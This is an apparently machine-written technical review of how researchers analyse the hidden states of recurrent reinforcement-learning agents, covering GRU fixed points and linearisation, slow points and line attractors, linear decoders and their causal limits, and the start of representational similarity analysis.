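# Dynamical-systems and representational-similarity analysis of the hidden states of recurrent reinforcement-learning agents

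## Recurrent agents, their hidden states and the linear decoder

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and changes its parameters to collect more reward later. Many agents see only part of their environment at any moment, so they need a memory. The usual choice is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of unit activities, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next. An agent whose decisions depend on this state is a recurrent agent. To learn what information the hidden state contains, researchers have borrowed two families of methods from neuroscience. Dynamical-systems analysis studies how the state moves, including where it settles, where it drifts, and whether it circles. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) studies the distances between the states that different situations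 produce. A simpler tool, the linear decoder, tests whether a weighted sum of the activities gives the value of a chosen variable.

### A cue seen once and needed later

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) studies recurrent agents in several environments, including the T-Maze. The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, and its first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down beyond the junction. This cue appears only once, so the agent must remember it until it reaches the junction, perhaps fifty steps later, to know which way to turn. The agent receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall.

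Under partial observability, a single observation does not reveal the full state of the environment, so the agent must rely on its history, the sequence of all observations and actions so far. The history gets longer at every step, but a network has a fixed number of units, so the agent must compress the history. In the T-Maze, it can compress the history drastically, because one remembered bit is enough at the junction.

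Probability theory supplies a standard for what a good summary contains. The belief state is the exact posterior probability of each environment state given the history. Write $b_t(s)$ for the belief in state $s$ at time $t$, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $O(o \mid s')$ for the probability of observation $o$ in $s'$. Then

$$b_t(s') = \frac{O(o_t \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o_t \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)}.$$

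The inner sum gives the predicted probability of each new state of the environment. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how probable the new observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the T-Maze cue were right only 80% of the time and the agent could look at it more than once. Starting from even odds, one "up" reading gives a belief of 0.80 in "up". A second independent "up" reading raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and a contrary third reading brings it back to 0.80.

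The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the best return an agent can expect from a given history depends on that history only through the belief. But computing it takes a full model of the environment, which a learning agent does not have, and Lambrechts and colleagues note that the sums are generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous. The belief also covers every state of the environment, including those with no bearing on reward. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, raise this as an objection to the belief as a model of what animals compute. The belief is therefore useful mainly as a standard for comparison. Each new belief is a function of the old belief, the last action and the new observation, and a recurrent network updates its hidden state in the same form. This similarity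 is a reason to look for beliefs in hidden states, but it is not evidence that they are there, since a network with random weights shares it.

### The gated recurrent unit

A common choice of network is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced for translating text. At each step it takes an input $x_t$ (the observation, often joined with the previous action) and the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$, and computes

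$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$
$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t.$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned parameters, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The vector $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate for the new state. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. When it is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input. The update gate $z_t$ then mixes the old state and the candidate separately for each unit, keeping the old value when $z_t$ is near 1 and replacing it with the candidate when $z_t$ is near 0.

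Over a long corridor, small differences in an update gate near 1 have a large effect on how much of the cue a unit retains. If a unit stores the cue as the value 1 and its candidate stays at 0, an update gate of 0.99 leaves 0.61 of the stored value after fifty steps, while a gate of 0.9 leaves 0.005. A GRU can also hold a value with a lower gate if the candidate keeps regenerating it through the recurrent weights. The stored value is then at a fixed point, a state that the network maps to itself. The hidden state cannot grow without bound, because each new value is a weighted average of the old one and a number between −1 and 1. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, note that every coordinate ends up within that range.

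Definitions of the GRU differ in two ways that cause confusion. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) swaps the roles of $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$, so that an update gate near 1 overwrites the memory. The *GRU* in PyTorch, a widely used software library, applies the reset gate after the multiplication by $U_h$ instead of before it, for efficiency. The two placements of the reset gate give different functions with different derivatives, so anyone who computes derivatives of a trained GRU has to use the form in which it was trained.

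### What training asks of the hidden state

Small output layers, called heads, turn the hidden state $h_t$ into decisions. A policy head gives a probability for each action. A value head gives an estimate $\hat V_t$ of the value, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. In the networks of Hennig and colleagues, the value head is a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$, $\hat V_t = w^\top h_t$. Some agents have a head that estimates a separate value for each action, and they pick the action with the highest value.

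Temporal-difference learning trains a value head by comparing successive estimates. The temporal-difference error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t,$$

where $r_t$ here is the reward, not the reset gate. If the estimate in one corridor cell is 3.0, the estimate in the next is 3.5, the reward is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.98, the error is 0.43: the first estimate was too low. The algorithm then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that raises $\hat V_t$, in proportion to the error. The correction passes back through earlier time steps into the gates and recurrent weights, and in this way a reward at the junction can come to shape how the network stores a cue from the start.

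Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, trains the policy head as well. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates how much better each action turned out than the value head had predicted. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable. To keep one batch from changing the policy too far, PPO's objective gives no added benefit for pushing the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained 128-unit GRU agents with a band from 0.8 to 1.2.

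In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent trains over many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard setup, in which the agent plays several episodes of the same task, such as one maze with one goal. The hidden state carries over when the environment resets between episodes, and training maximises the return over the whole series. If an agent searches for the goal in its first episode and walks straight to it in its third, it must have kept what it learned in the hidden state. Formally, this is again partial observability, where the part of the state that the agent cannot see is the identity of the task.

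None of these objectives includes a term that encourages the hidden state to encode beliefs or to have simple geometry or dynamics. Any such structure that appears after training is a by-product of learning to earn or predict reward.

### Counting dimensions

A recording from a 128-unit agent is a table with 128 numbers for every time step. The standard first analysis is principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average hidden state, computes the covariance matrix of the units, and rotates the axes so that the first lies along the direction of greatest variance and each later axis lies along the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ along these axes are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In example networks of 50 units, Hennig and colleagues found that the first two components accounted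 for 83% of the variance in one task and 79% in another, so a two-dimensional plot loses fairly little.

The participation ratio condenses the whole list of variances into one number:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and $n$ when $n$ directions share it equally. For example, if four units have component variances of 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the variances sum to 10 and their squares sum to 45.5, so the ratio is $10^2/45.5$, or about 2.2. This is consistent with the first two directions holding 90% of the variance.

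Both measures are based on variance, and a direction's variance need not reflect its importance. For example, the hidden state could have a fifth direction with variance 0.05, along which it sits at +0.22 when the T-Maze cue was "up" and at −0.22 when it was "down". Adding this direction barely changes the participation ratio, from 2.20 to 2.22, and a plot of the first two components would not show the cue, although the agent's choice at the junction might depend on that direction alone. Both measures also depend on where the agent spends its time, so fifty steps in the corridor outweigh one step at the junction.

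### The linear decoder

A linear decoder would find the cue at once. For a continuous variable $y$, such as position or the belief in one state, it is usually a ridge regression: after training, with the agent's weights frozen, the researcher records hidden states and picks the weights $w$ and offset $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \left(w^\top h_t + c - y_t\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The penalty $\alpha$ keeps the weights small. For a categorical variable, the decoder is a logistic regression, which returns a probability for each category. Researchers who study language models often call such a decoder a "probing classifier". *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses.

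The decoder must be scored on data that was not used to fit it. Neighbouring time steps have nearly identical hidden states, so Allchin splits the data by whole episodes, using 70% for fitting and 30% for testing, and measures accuracy relative to always guessing the most common category. If that guess is right 60% of the time and the decoder is right 90% of the time, the decoder has achieved (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 75%, of the possible improvement. A second baseline is the same network with random, untrained recurrent weights. This baseline can be surprisingly high, because random recurrent networks retain information about recent inputs, and with enough units a regression can decode a good deal from it. In one task of Hennig and colleagues, a linear readout explained 41% of the variance of a 25-state belief before the GRU was trained and 67% afterwards.

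If a decoder scores above these floors, the variable is linearly available, meaning that a fixed weighted sum of the activities recovers it on fresh data. Failure is less conclusive, because the network may hold the variable in a form that no weighted sum recovers. Allchin checked for this in agents that had to steer a small hidden machine into an accepting state. The agents chose about half of the machine's input symbols and never saw which state it was in. For 106 of 153 randomly generated machines, the linear decoder recovered less than half of the possible gain. A nonlinear decoder changed the result for only three of the 106, so most of these agents seem not to have learned the state at all.

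A linear decoder can succeed even if the agent doesn't use the decoded variable. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, calls a variable weakly decodable if a decoder works on new data of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the decoder still works, without refitting, after the experimenter alters the inputs that the variable depends on. Steerability is the further claim that the model relies on the signal in choosing what to do. Only an intervention, in which the experimenter edits the activations and observes the behaviour, can test this claim.

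A decoder can read a belief accurately from a network's activations and still be a poor guide to changing the network's predictions. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted decoders to a small transformer, which has no recurrent hidden state. The transformer predicts the output of a three-state random process for which the exact belief can be computed. On held-out sequences, a decoder fitted without a penalty had about a tenth of the error of a ridge decoder (0.00043 against 0.0049). But moving the activations along the unpenalised decoder's directions hardly changed the network's predictions, while using the ridge decoder's directions changed them largely as the new belief required.

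Their explanation is arithmetic, and it applies to recurrent agents as much as to transformers. Along principal component $i$, with variance $\lambda_i$ and covariance $c_i$ with the target over $n$ samples, the decoder's weight is

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha/n}.$$

Suppose one component has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the decoded variable, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the decoder points almost entirely along the component that barely varies. With $\alpha/n$ at 0.01, the weights become 0.25 and 0.1. The penalty fixes this problem but doesn't guarantee that the network uses the decoder's direction. Emneby and colleagues also chose their penalty by the result of the intervention. Held-out error is the more usual criterion, but on the small transformer it would have favoured the decoder that had no steering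 effect.

The evidence for recurrent networks is thinner and more mixed. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in a recurrent puzzle-solving model, the directions found by linear decoders had no special causal role when the experimenters projected them out. Allchin tested GRU agents on a task where the symbols must end in 101. The machine's state was easy to decode, and he edited the hidden state along the decoded direction to see whether the agent's preferred action switched to the one that fitted the new state. Across five training runs, it switched in 4% to 47% of cases, against 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. Two of the five runs were no better than random. Allchin rightly does not conclude that those two agents ignore the state, since the edits may simply have been poor. Still, editing the decoded state affected behaviour quite differently across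 runs with the same task, algorithm and architecture.

A decoder identifies the variables that can be read from a hidden state, RSA describes the geometry of the hidden states, and dynamical-systems analysis describes how they move, in terms of fixed points and of attractors, the sets towards which nearby states converge. The three analyses could agree in the T-Maze. For example, the cue might be decodable all along the corridor, "up" states might lie far from "down" states, and the network might settle at one of two fixed points until the junction. But the analyses could also disagree, because in a network without noise, a trace of the cue that has faded to 0.005 of its original size may still decode perfectly while contributing almost nothing to any distance and belonging to no attractor. When researchers apply all three to the same trained agent, do the results agree, and if not, which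 of them reflect how the agent works?

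## How fixed points and linearisation describe a GRU

In dynamical-systems analysis, the researcher first holds the network's input constant and asks where the hidden state goes. This simplification is close to the agent's real situation in the corridor of the T-Maze, where one cell looks much like the next. There, the researcher wants to know whether the hidden state settles in different places after an "up" cue and after a "down" cue. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, set out the procedure that current software still follows. Their networks ran in continuous time, whereas the version below is for networks that update in steps, as a GRU does.

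### The search for fixed points

Write $F(h, x)$ for the new hidden state that the network computes from the old state $h$ and the input $x$. The researcher freezes the input at some value $x^*$ and defines

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, x^*) - h \rVert^2.$$

The vector inside the bars is the change in the state over one step, so $q$ is half the squared speed. It is zero exactly at the fixed points and small at slow points, where the state moves so little that it is effectively fixed during a task.

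The next step is to minimise $q$ by gradient descent on $h$, keeping the network's weights fixed. Because $q$ usually has many minima, the descent has to start from many points. Sussillo and Barak used states that the network had visited during its task. Minimising $q$ finds both stable fixed points and saddles, because $q$ depends only on the state's speed and not on its direction of motion. Running the network until it settles would be simpler, but it would miss the saddles, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few.

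Many descents end in the same place, so the researcher removes duplicates. By default, two Python packages for this search, canns and rnntoolkit, treat points within a tolerance of 0.001 as duplicates and exclude distant outliers.

What remains is a list of points, and the Jacobian describes how the network behaves near each of them. Its entries are the derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial F_i / \partial h_j$ at the fixed point $h^*$. A small displacement $\delta$ from $h^*$ evolves approximately as $\delta_t = J\,\delta_{t-1}$, which is the linearisation. Along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement by $\lambda$. If $|\lambda| < 1$ the displacement shrinks, with a time constant of

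$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

steps, after which 37% of it remains. If $|\lambda| > 1$ it grows. A complex pair of eigenvalues $|\lambda|e^{\pm i\omega}$ adds a rotation of $\omega$ radians per step. The last stage is a plot of the points and the network's trajectories in the first two or three principal components.

Sussillo and Barak tried this on a 1,000-unit network with three outputs, each of which had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input channel. Descents from 600 visited states led to 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three signs. Of the other 18, 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network used the saddles, they varied the size of a pulse that normally flips one output. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle, then crossed to the neighbouring memory. This is better evidence than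 the list of points alone, because it connects a particular saddle with a particular change in the output.

### What the update gate does and doesn't change

In a GRU the fixed points have a special form. Write $n(h)$ for the candidate state, which the previous section wrote as $\tilde h_t$, now as a function of $h$ with the input frozen. At a fixed point

$$h = z \odot h + (1 - z) \odot n(h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1 - z) \odot \big(h - n(h)\big) = 0.$$

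The logistic function never reaches 1, so every entry of $1 - z$ is positive and can be divided out, leaving $h = n(h)$. The fixed points are therefore the states that equal their own candidate, and the update gate does not affect where they lie.

It does affect the motion around them. Differentiating the update gives

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(z) + \mathrm{diag}(1 - z)\,\frac{\partial n}{\partial h} + \mathrm{diag}(h - n)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}.$$

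Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, write out this Jacobian in full. The last term describes how the gate itself responds to the state, and it vanishes at a fixed point because $h = n$ there. For the GRU as Cho and colleagues defined it, the middle derivative is

$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial h} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - n^2)\, U_h \big[\mathrm{diag}(r) + \mathrm{diag}\big(h \odot r \odot (1 - r)\big)\, U_r\big].$$

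The reset gate, unlike the update gate, appears inside $n$, so it can move fixed points, create them and remove them.

If every unit has the same update gate $z$, each eigenvalue $\mu$ of $\partial n/\partial h$ gives an eigenvalue $\lambda = z + (1 - z)\mu$ of the whole network, or equivalently $1 - \lambda = (1 - z)(1 - \mu)$. Raising the gate from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore reduces every eigenvalue's distance from 1 to a fifth of what it was.

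### A GRU with one unit

The smallest numerical example is one unit with no input, no bias in the candidate, a constant update gate, and a constant reset gate of 0.5. The candidate is $n(h) = \tanh(0.5\,U h)$, where $U$ is the unit's weight onto itself, and its slope at zero is $0.5\,U$.

| $U$ | Update gate | Fixed point | $\lambda$ | Behaviour nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | ±0.96 | 0.58 | decays, about 2 steps |
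| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | grows by half each step |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | marginal |
| 1.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.975 | decays, about 40 steps |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.995 | decays, about 200 steps |

With $U = 4$ the unit works as a switch. It settles near +0.96 if it starts above the unstable fixed point at 0, and near −0.96 if it starts below. With $U = 1.9$ the only fixed point is 0, and the state always returns to it, but slowly. The last two rows have the same fixed point and differ only in the update gate, which makes the memory five times longer.

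A long time constant is not the same as a lasting memory. The switch has a time constant of only 2 steps but holds the sign of its state indefinitely, while the unit in the last row has a time constant of 200 steps and eventually loses what it stored. Suppose each stores the T-Maze cue as a positive or negative value. After 50 steps, the slow unit still has 78% of its stored value, so a linear decoder would read the cue perfectly from either unit. The fixed points predict a difference that appears only in a longer corridor. After 1,000 steps, the switch is still at ±0.96, but the slow unit has less than 1% of its value left, which a little noise would obscure.

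The marginal case, $U = 2$, shows a limit of linearisation. The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies the method by showing that the dynamics near a fixed point are qualitatively those of the linearised system, provided that no eigenvalue has size exactly 1. At $U = 2$ the eigenvalue is 1, so the theorem does not apply. The linearised unit would hold any value forever, but the real one decays because $\tanh(h)$ is slightly smaller than $h$. Starting from 0.5, it falls to about 0.1 after 300 steps. Memory tends to push eigenvalues towards 1, so the linear description is weakest where researchers studying recurrent agents would most like to use it. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge this limitation and report that it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice.

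### Slow points

A network can hold a value for long enough to complete a task without having a fixed point there. If we add a constant of −0.55 inside the candidate of the switch, so that $n(h) = \tanh(2h - 0.55)$, the upper stable point and the unstable point merge and disappear, leaving only the fixed point at −0.99. But near 0.7 the candidate is still almost equal to the state, so the state moves by only about 0.004 per step there and takes about 43 steps to drift from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent with a forty-step corridor could store "up" in this way, and a researcher who looked only for exact fixed points would conclude that it could not store the cue.

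Sussillo and Barak's search finds both fixed points and ghosts, their term for the remnants of vanished fixed points. It can find ghosts because $q$ can have a minimum above zero. The gradient of $q$ is $(J - I)^\top (F(h, x^*) - h)$, which is zero if the state doesn't move, and also if the movement $F(h, x^*) - h$ is a left eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue 1.

How small $q$ must be depends on the task. At the default final threshold in canns, $10^{-8}$, the hidden state moves 0.00014 per step, or 0.007 over fifty steps in a constant direction. That is negligible if the states that store the network's memories are a distance of 1 apart.

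In one step, a GRU's state moves by $(1 - z) \odot (n - h)$, which is small if the state is close to its candidate or if the update gate is close to 1. A single unit with a gate of 0.9999 passes the $10^{-8}$ threshold even when its candidate is a full unit away. Such a unit holds its value over fifty steps, but by a different mechanism from the switch, and an observation that lowers the gate will erase that value. Jordan and colleagues therefore recommend examining the update gate separately. Reporting the size of $n - h$ beside $q$ also helps.

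The Jacobian term that vanishes at a fixed point is nonzero at a slow point, where it can greatly change the estimated time constant. For a single unit with a gate of 0.99, an update-gate weight of 2, and a candidate that is 0.5 below the state and does not vary with it, including the term raises $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 and the time constant from about 100 steps to about 10,000. Software that differentiates the whole update includes this term, but a hand-written fixed-point formula omits it.

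### Lines and planes of slow points

Some tasks require an agent to remember a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a running total of evidence. The textbook solution is a line attractor, a continuous line of fixed points to which the hidden state returns if it is pushed off the line. The linearisation at each of these points has an eigenvalue of 1 in the direction of the line, and its other eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1. Remembering two such quantities would require a plane of fixed points.

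Sussillo and Barak found an approximate version of such a plane in a 100-unit network trained to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. The slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet. At each of them, small perturbations hardly decayed along two directions and decayed fast along the other 98. Only two points on the sheet were slow enough to count as fixed. Elsewhere the state drifted so slowly that they ran the network for 1,000 seconds to trace the drift, whereas a trial with a new pulse took about 30 seconds. When they added random noise to the recurrent weights, the sheet stayed in about the same place, but the state moved faster there, and the output began to drift.

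They also tested whether the linearisations could stand in for the network. They replaced the network at each moment with its linearisation at the nearest slow point, and read both remembered values from the state with a linear regression. The linearised system stored a new pulse almost as the network did, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but it was less accurate at moving the previous pulse into the older slot, where the error was 0.074.

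The linearisation also shows which inputs a line attractor accumulates. Let $B$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to the input, and let $\ell$ be the left eigenvector of $J$ for the eigenvalue near 1, so that $\ell^\top J = \lambda \ell^\top$. Multiplying the linearised update by $\ell^\top$ gives

$$\ell^\top \delta_t = \lambda\, \ell^\top \delta_{t-1} + \ell^\top B\,(x_t - x^*).$$

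With $\lambda$ near 1 this is a running sum, and each input contributes in proportion to $\ell^\top B$. Smith and colleagues call $\ell$ the selection vector. They trained ungated 128-unit networks on two streams of noisy numbers, with a context signal indicating which stream to add up. Each context had its own line attractor. The selection vector projected strongly onto the relevant stream's input direction and was nearly orthogonal to the other stream's.

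The selection vector is a linear readout, like a decoder, but it comes from the network's derivatives and needs no labelled data. The two can point in different directions. For example, if the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.5), the line attractor lies along the first unit. Since the recorded states sit on that line, a ridge decoder fitted to them would read only the first unit, whereas the selection vector is (1, 2). If an input then raises the second unit by 1, the decoder's output doesn't change immediately, but the state moves along the line by a total of 1 after one step, 1.5 after two, and eventually 2. In this case the decoder correctly reads what the network has stored but doesn't show how a new input will change it.

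Gated networks also acquire slow directions easily. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, analysed a continuous-time relative of the GRU with random weights. As its update gates became more switch-like, the network gained more slow directions and its unstable directions weakened. In the limit of perfect switches, it became marginally stable over a wide range of parameters and could integrate inputs without fine tuning. Can and colleagues found that larger weights into the update gate similarly moved more eigenvalues close to 1 in random GRUs. Eigenvalues near 1 in a trained agent are therefore weak evidence that it has learned a memory, since the untrained control may also have many of them. The comparison should also test whether the slow directions receive the relevant inputs and affect the action.

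### The repertoire of two units

Jordan and colleagues asked what very small GRUs can do without input. They replaced the stepwise update with the differential equation it approximates, $\dot h = (1 - z) \odot (n(h) - h)$, and plotted its flow for one and two units.

A single GRU unit can have one stable point, two stable points with an unstable one between them, or, in the borderline case, a point that attracts from one side only. Two independent units with two stable points each give four stable states and nine fixed points in all. With the reset gate, the largest number observed was 11 fixed points, which the paper interprets as five discrete memory states. Without the reset gate, the paper puts the limit at four stable states. Two units can also produce a limit cycle, a closed orbit that attracts nearby trajectories. In one family of weights, the cycle grows until it touches a saddle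 and then disappears. The catalogue covers only the smallest networks, and the paper does not claim that it is complete.

They found no continuous attractor. The closest was a short stretch of very slow flow, which they call a pseudo-line attractor. In a separate test, they trained two-unit GRUs to predict 29 steps of three target systems. The GRUs reproduced a limit cycle, but for a straight line attractor they learned short stretches of slow flow around separate fixed points. The GRUs failed to reproduce a ring attractor, a circle on which every point is fixed, and the trained network had a handful of isolated fixed points instead.

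Jordan and colleagues suggest that GRUs may be unable to learn continuous attractors in any finite number of dimensions. Their evidence is limited, since they trained networks of at most 16 units, with three random starts for each size, and offered no proof. The error on the ring also fell as they added units. An agent may not need an exact ring. Its episodes are finite, so a chain of slow points is enough if the state drifts too little during an episode to change the agent's choice.

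The continuous-time picture can also differ from the behaviour of a trained agent's stepwise GRU. One family of networks studied by Jordan and colleagues sets $U_h$ to 3 times a rotation by an angle $\alpha$, with both gates at 0.5. At $\alpha = 60°$ their differential equation settles at the origin, and a cycle appears only when the angle falls to about 47°. The stepwise GRU with the same weights has eigenvalues $0.5 + 0.75\,e^{\pm i\alpha}$ at the origin. At 60° these have magnitude 1.09, so the state spirals outwards. Raising the update gate to 0.9 reduces the magnitude to 0.98, and the state spirals inwards, as in the continuous version. Jordan and colleagues propose treating the extra behaviour of the stepwise network as a numerical anomaly, which makes sense when modelling a continuous physical system. But an agent acts through the stepwise network, so the analysis should use the stepwise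 Jacobian.

They also set the update gate aside, arguing that it changes only the speed of the flow and not its structure. This is true of the fixed points' positions. In continuous time it is also true of the whole flow if all units share one gate value, but it can fail if they don't. Suppose the origin is a fixed point where $\partial n/\partial h$ has rows (2, −3) and (2, −1). With both gates at 0.9, a disturbance dies away. Raising the second gate to 0.975 makes it grow, although the fixed point has not moved.

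### Which input to freeze

This analysis assumes a constant input, but an agent's actions keep changing what it observes. Sussillo and Barak chose the input to suit the task. For the network that remembered signs, they left out the pulses because these were brief and the interesting behaviour happened between them. Another of their networks, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, specified by a constant input. They included this input in the analysis, and each fixed point existed only for a particular input value. For their two-stream task, Smith and colleagues held the context signal at its actual value and set the noisy streams to zero.

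Freezing the input at the wrong value can change the answer. The constant of −0.55 that removed a memory from the one-unit switch could have come from an observation, through the term $W_h x$. The researcher would then find two memories with the input frozen at zero, but only one with it frozen at that observation. Zero is a particularly doubtful choice if the agent's observations are one-hot vectors, in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, because the agent then never receives a vector of zeros. The observation also enters the update gate, so the memory may last 40 steps under one observation and 200 under another, even if both have the same fixed point.

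The obvious remedy is to repeat the search for each observation the agent commonly meets and compare the results. If the previous action is part of the input, the action held fixed should be one the policy would choose at the fixed point; otherwise the agent's next action would change the input. If the fixed points barely move from one observation to another, one set of them is an adequate description. If they move a lot, the hidden state is drawn towards points that keep shifting, and the researcher has to analyse the agent and environment as one system, in which limit cycles may matter more than fixed points.

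### Points the agent never reaches

A search can return fixed points that are irrelevant to the task. In the recorded tutorial *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, Pollock (2020) warns that it is easy to find points far from the states the network uses, and recommends starting the search close to those states. He also advises first forming a hypothesis about which fixed points would produce the observed behaviour, because a search will probably find some fixed points even in a network that makes no use of them.

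Some distant points are still useful, however, so how well the linearisation predicts the network's next states is a better criterion than distance for deciding which points to keep. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, the state circled far from the fixed point, yet the linearisation around that point closely predicted the frequency of the oscillation for all 51 inputs. To explain this, they compared the terms of the expansion and found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic one along each trajectory.

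An episode can also be too short for the agent's hidden state to reach a fixed point. If the time constant is 200 steps and the episode lasts 50, the state covers only about 22% of the distance before the episode ends. The agent's behaviour then depends on the path towards the fixed point, so a plot of fixed points alone would be misleading.

### Directions that PCA hides

A plot of principal components can also make distinct fixed points look like one. If the network had a stable point for each value of the low-variance T-Maze cue, at ±0.22, the two points would overlap in a plot of the first two components, even though they would be 0.44 apart, far beyond the tolerance for duplicates.

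Researchers can avoid this by searching for fixed points, measuring distances and computing eigenvalues in the full hidden state, and choosing the plot's axes afterwards. Sussillo and Barak did so when they examined a single transition between memories. The input pulse moved the state in a direction outside their first three components, so they plotted the third component against the input direction. Smith and colleagues plotted one memory network along its output weights, and for the two-stream task they used the direction of the line attractor and the two input directions. For an agent, the policy head's weights are a natural choice of axis, because separation along them directly changes the action probabilities.

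### Switching between linear models

A set of linearisations is not by itself a model of the whole network. The standard search doesn't specify which fixed point to use at a given state, so researchers usually choose the nearest. Errors also build up over time. When Smith and colleagues ran the linearised dynamics of a trained network forward for many steps, the trajectory diverged from the real one, so they had to restart the prediction from the true state at every step.

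Their remedy is to train a second system together with the recurrent network. A small auxiliary network takes the current state and returns a nearby point to expand around. The second system then makes a linear update using the recurrent network's Jacobian at that point. The training loss combines the task errors of both systems, a penalty if the expansion points are not fixed points of the recurrent network, and a penalty if the two systems' states differ. After training, the second system could run through a whole trial on its own with much less error than the standard method made in a single step.

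Joint training can change the network under study. On a three-channel memory task, an ordinary 100-unit GRU had stable points for the memories and saddles between them, much as in Sussillo and Barak's network. The GRU that Smith and colleagues trained jointly had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and any points between them were also marginally stable. The same change occurred when they started joint training from the weights of the trained ordinary GRU. In the two-stream task, which used ungated networks, joint training left the solution largely unchanged. The method is therefore good for building a network that is easy to analyse, but risky for explaining an agent that already exists. Freezing the agent's weights and training only the auxiliary network would avoid the problem, though the linear system would then probably fit less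 well.

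## How representational similarity is computed, and how it relates to a linear decoder

RSA compares two systems by the distances between states within each one and, unlike fixed-point analysis, ignores how the hidden state moves. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it so that neuroscientists could compare a brain recording with a computer model without matching measurement channels to model units. Two GRU agents pose the same matching problem, because unit 17 of one has no natural counterpart in the other. If the "up" states of the T-Maze lie far from the "down" states in both agents, the agents are alike in that respect, whichever units are responsible.

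### From hidden states to a table of distances

The researcher first chooses a set of conditions, such as every combination of corridor cell and cue, and averages the hidden states recorded in each one. This gives one vector $\bar h_i$ per condition. The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is the table of distances between all pairs of these vectors, for example the squared Euclidean distances

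$$D_{ij} = \lVert \bar h_i - \bar h_j \rVert^2.$$

The table is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so 100 conditions give 4,950 distinct numbers. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) describes the table as showing which distinctions the representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises.

Another common distance is 1 minus the correlation between two activity patterns. *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) uses this distance, which is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones. It suits a GRU less well than Euclidean distance because it can change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Flipping the sign of one unit, along with the weights into its candidate and out of the unit, preserves the network's behaviour and the Euclidean distances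 but generally changes the correlations across units.

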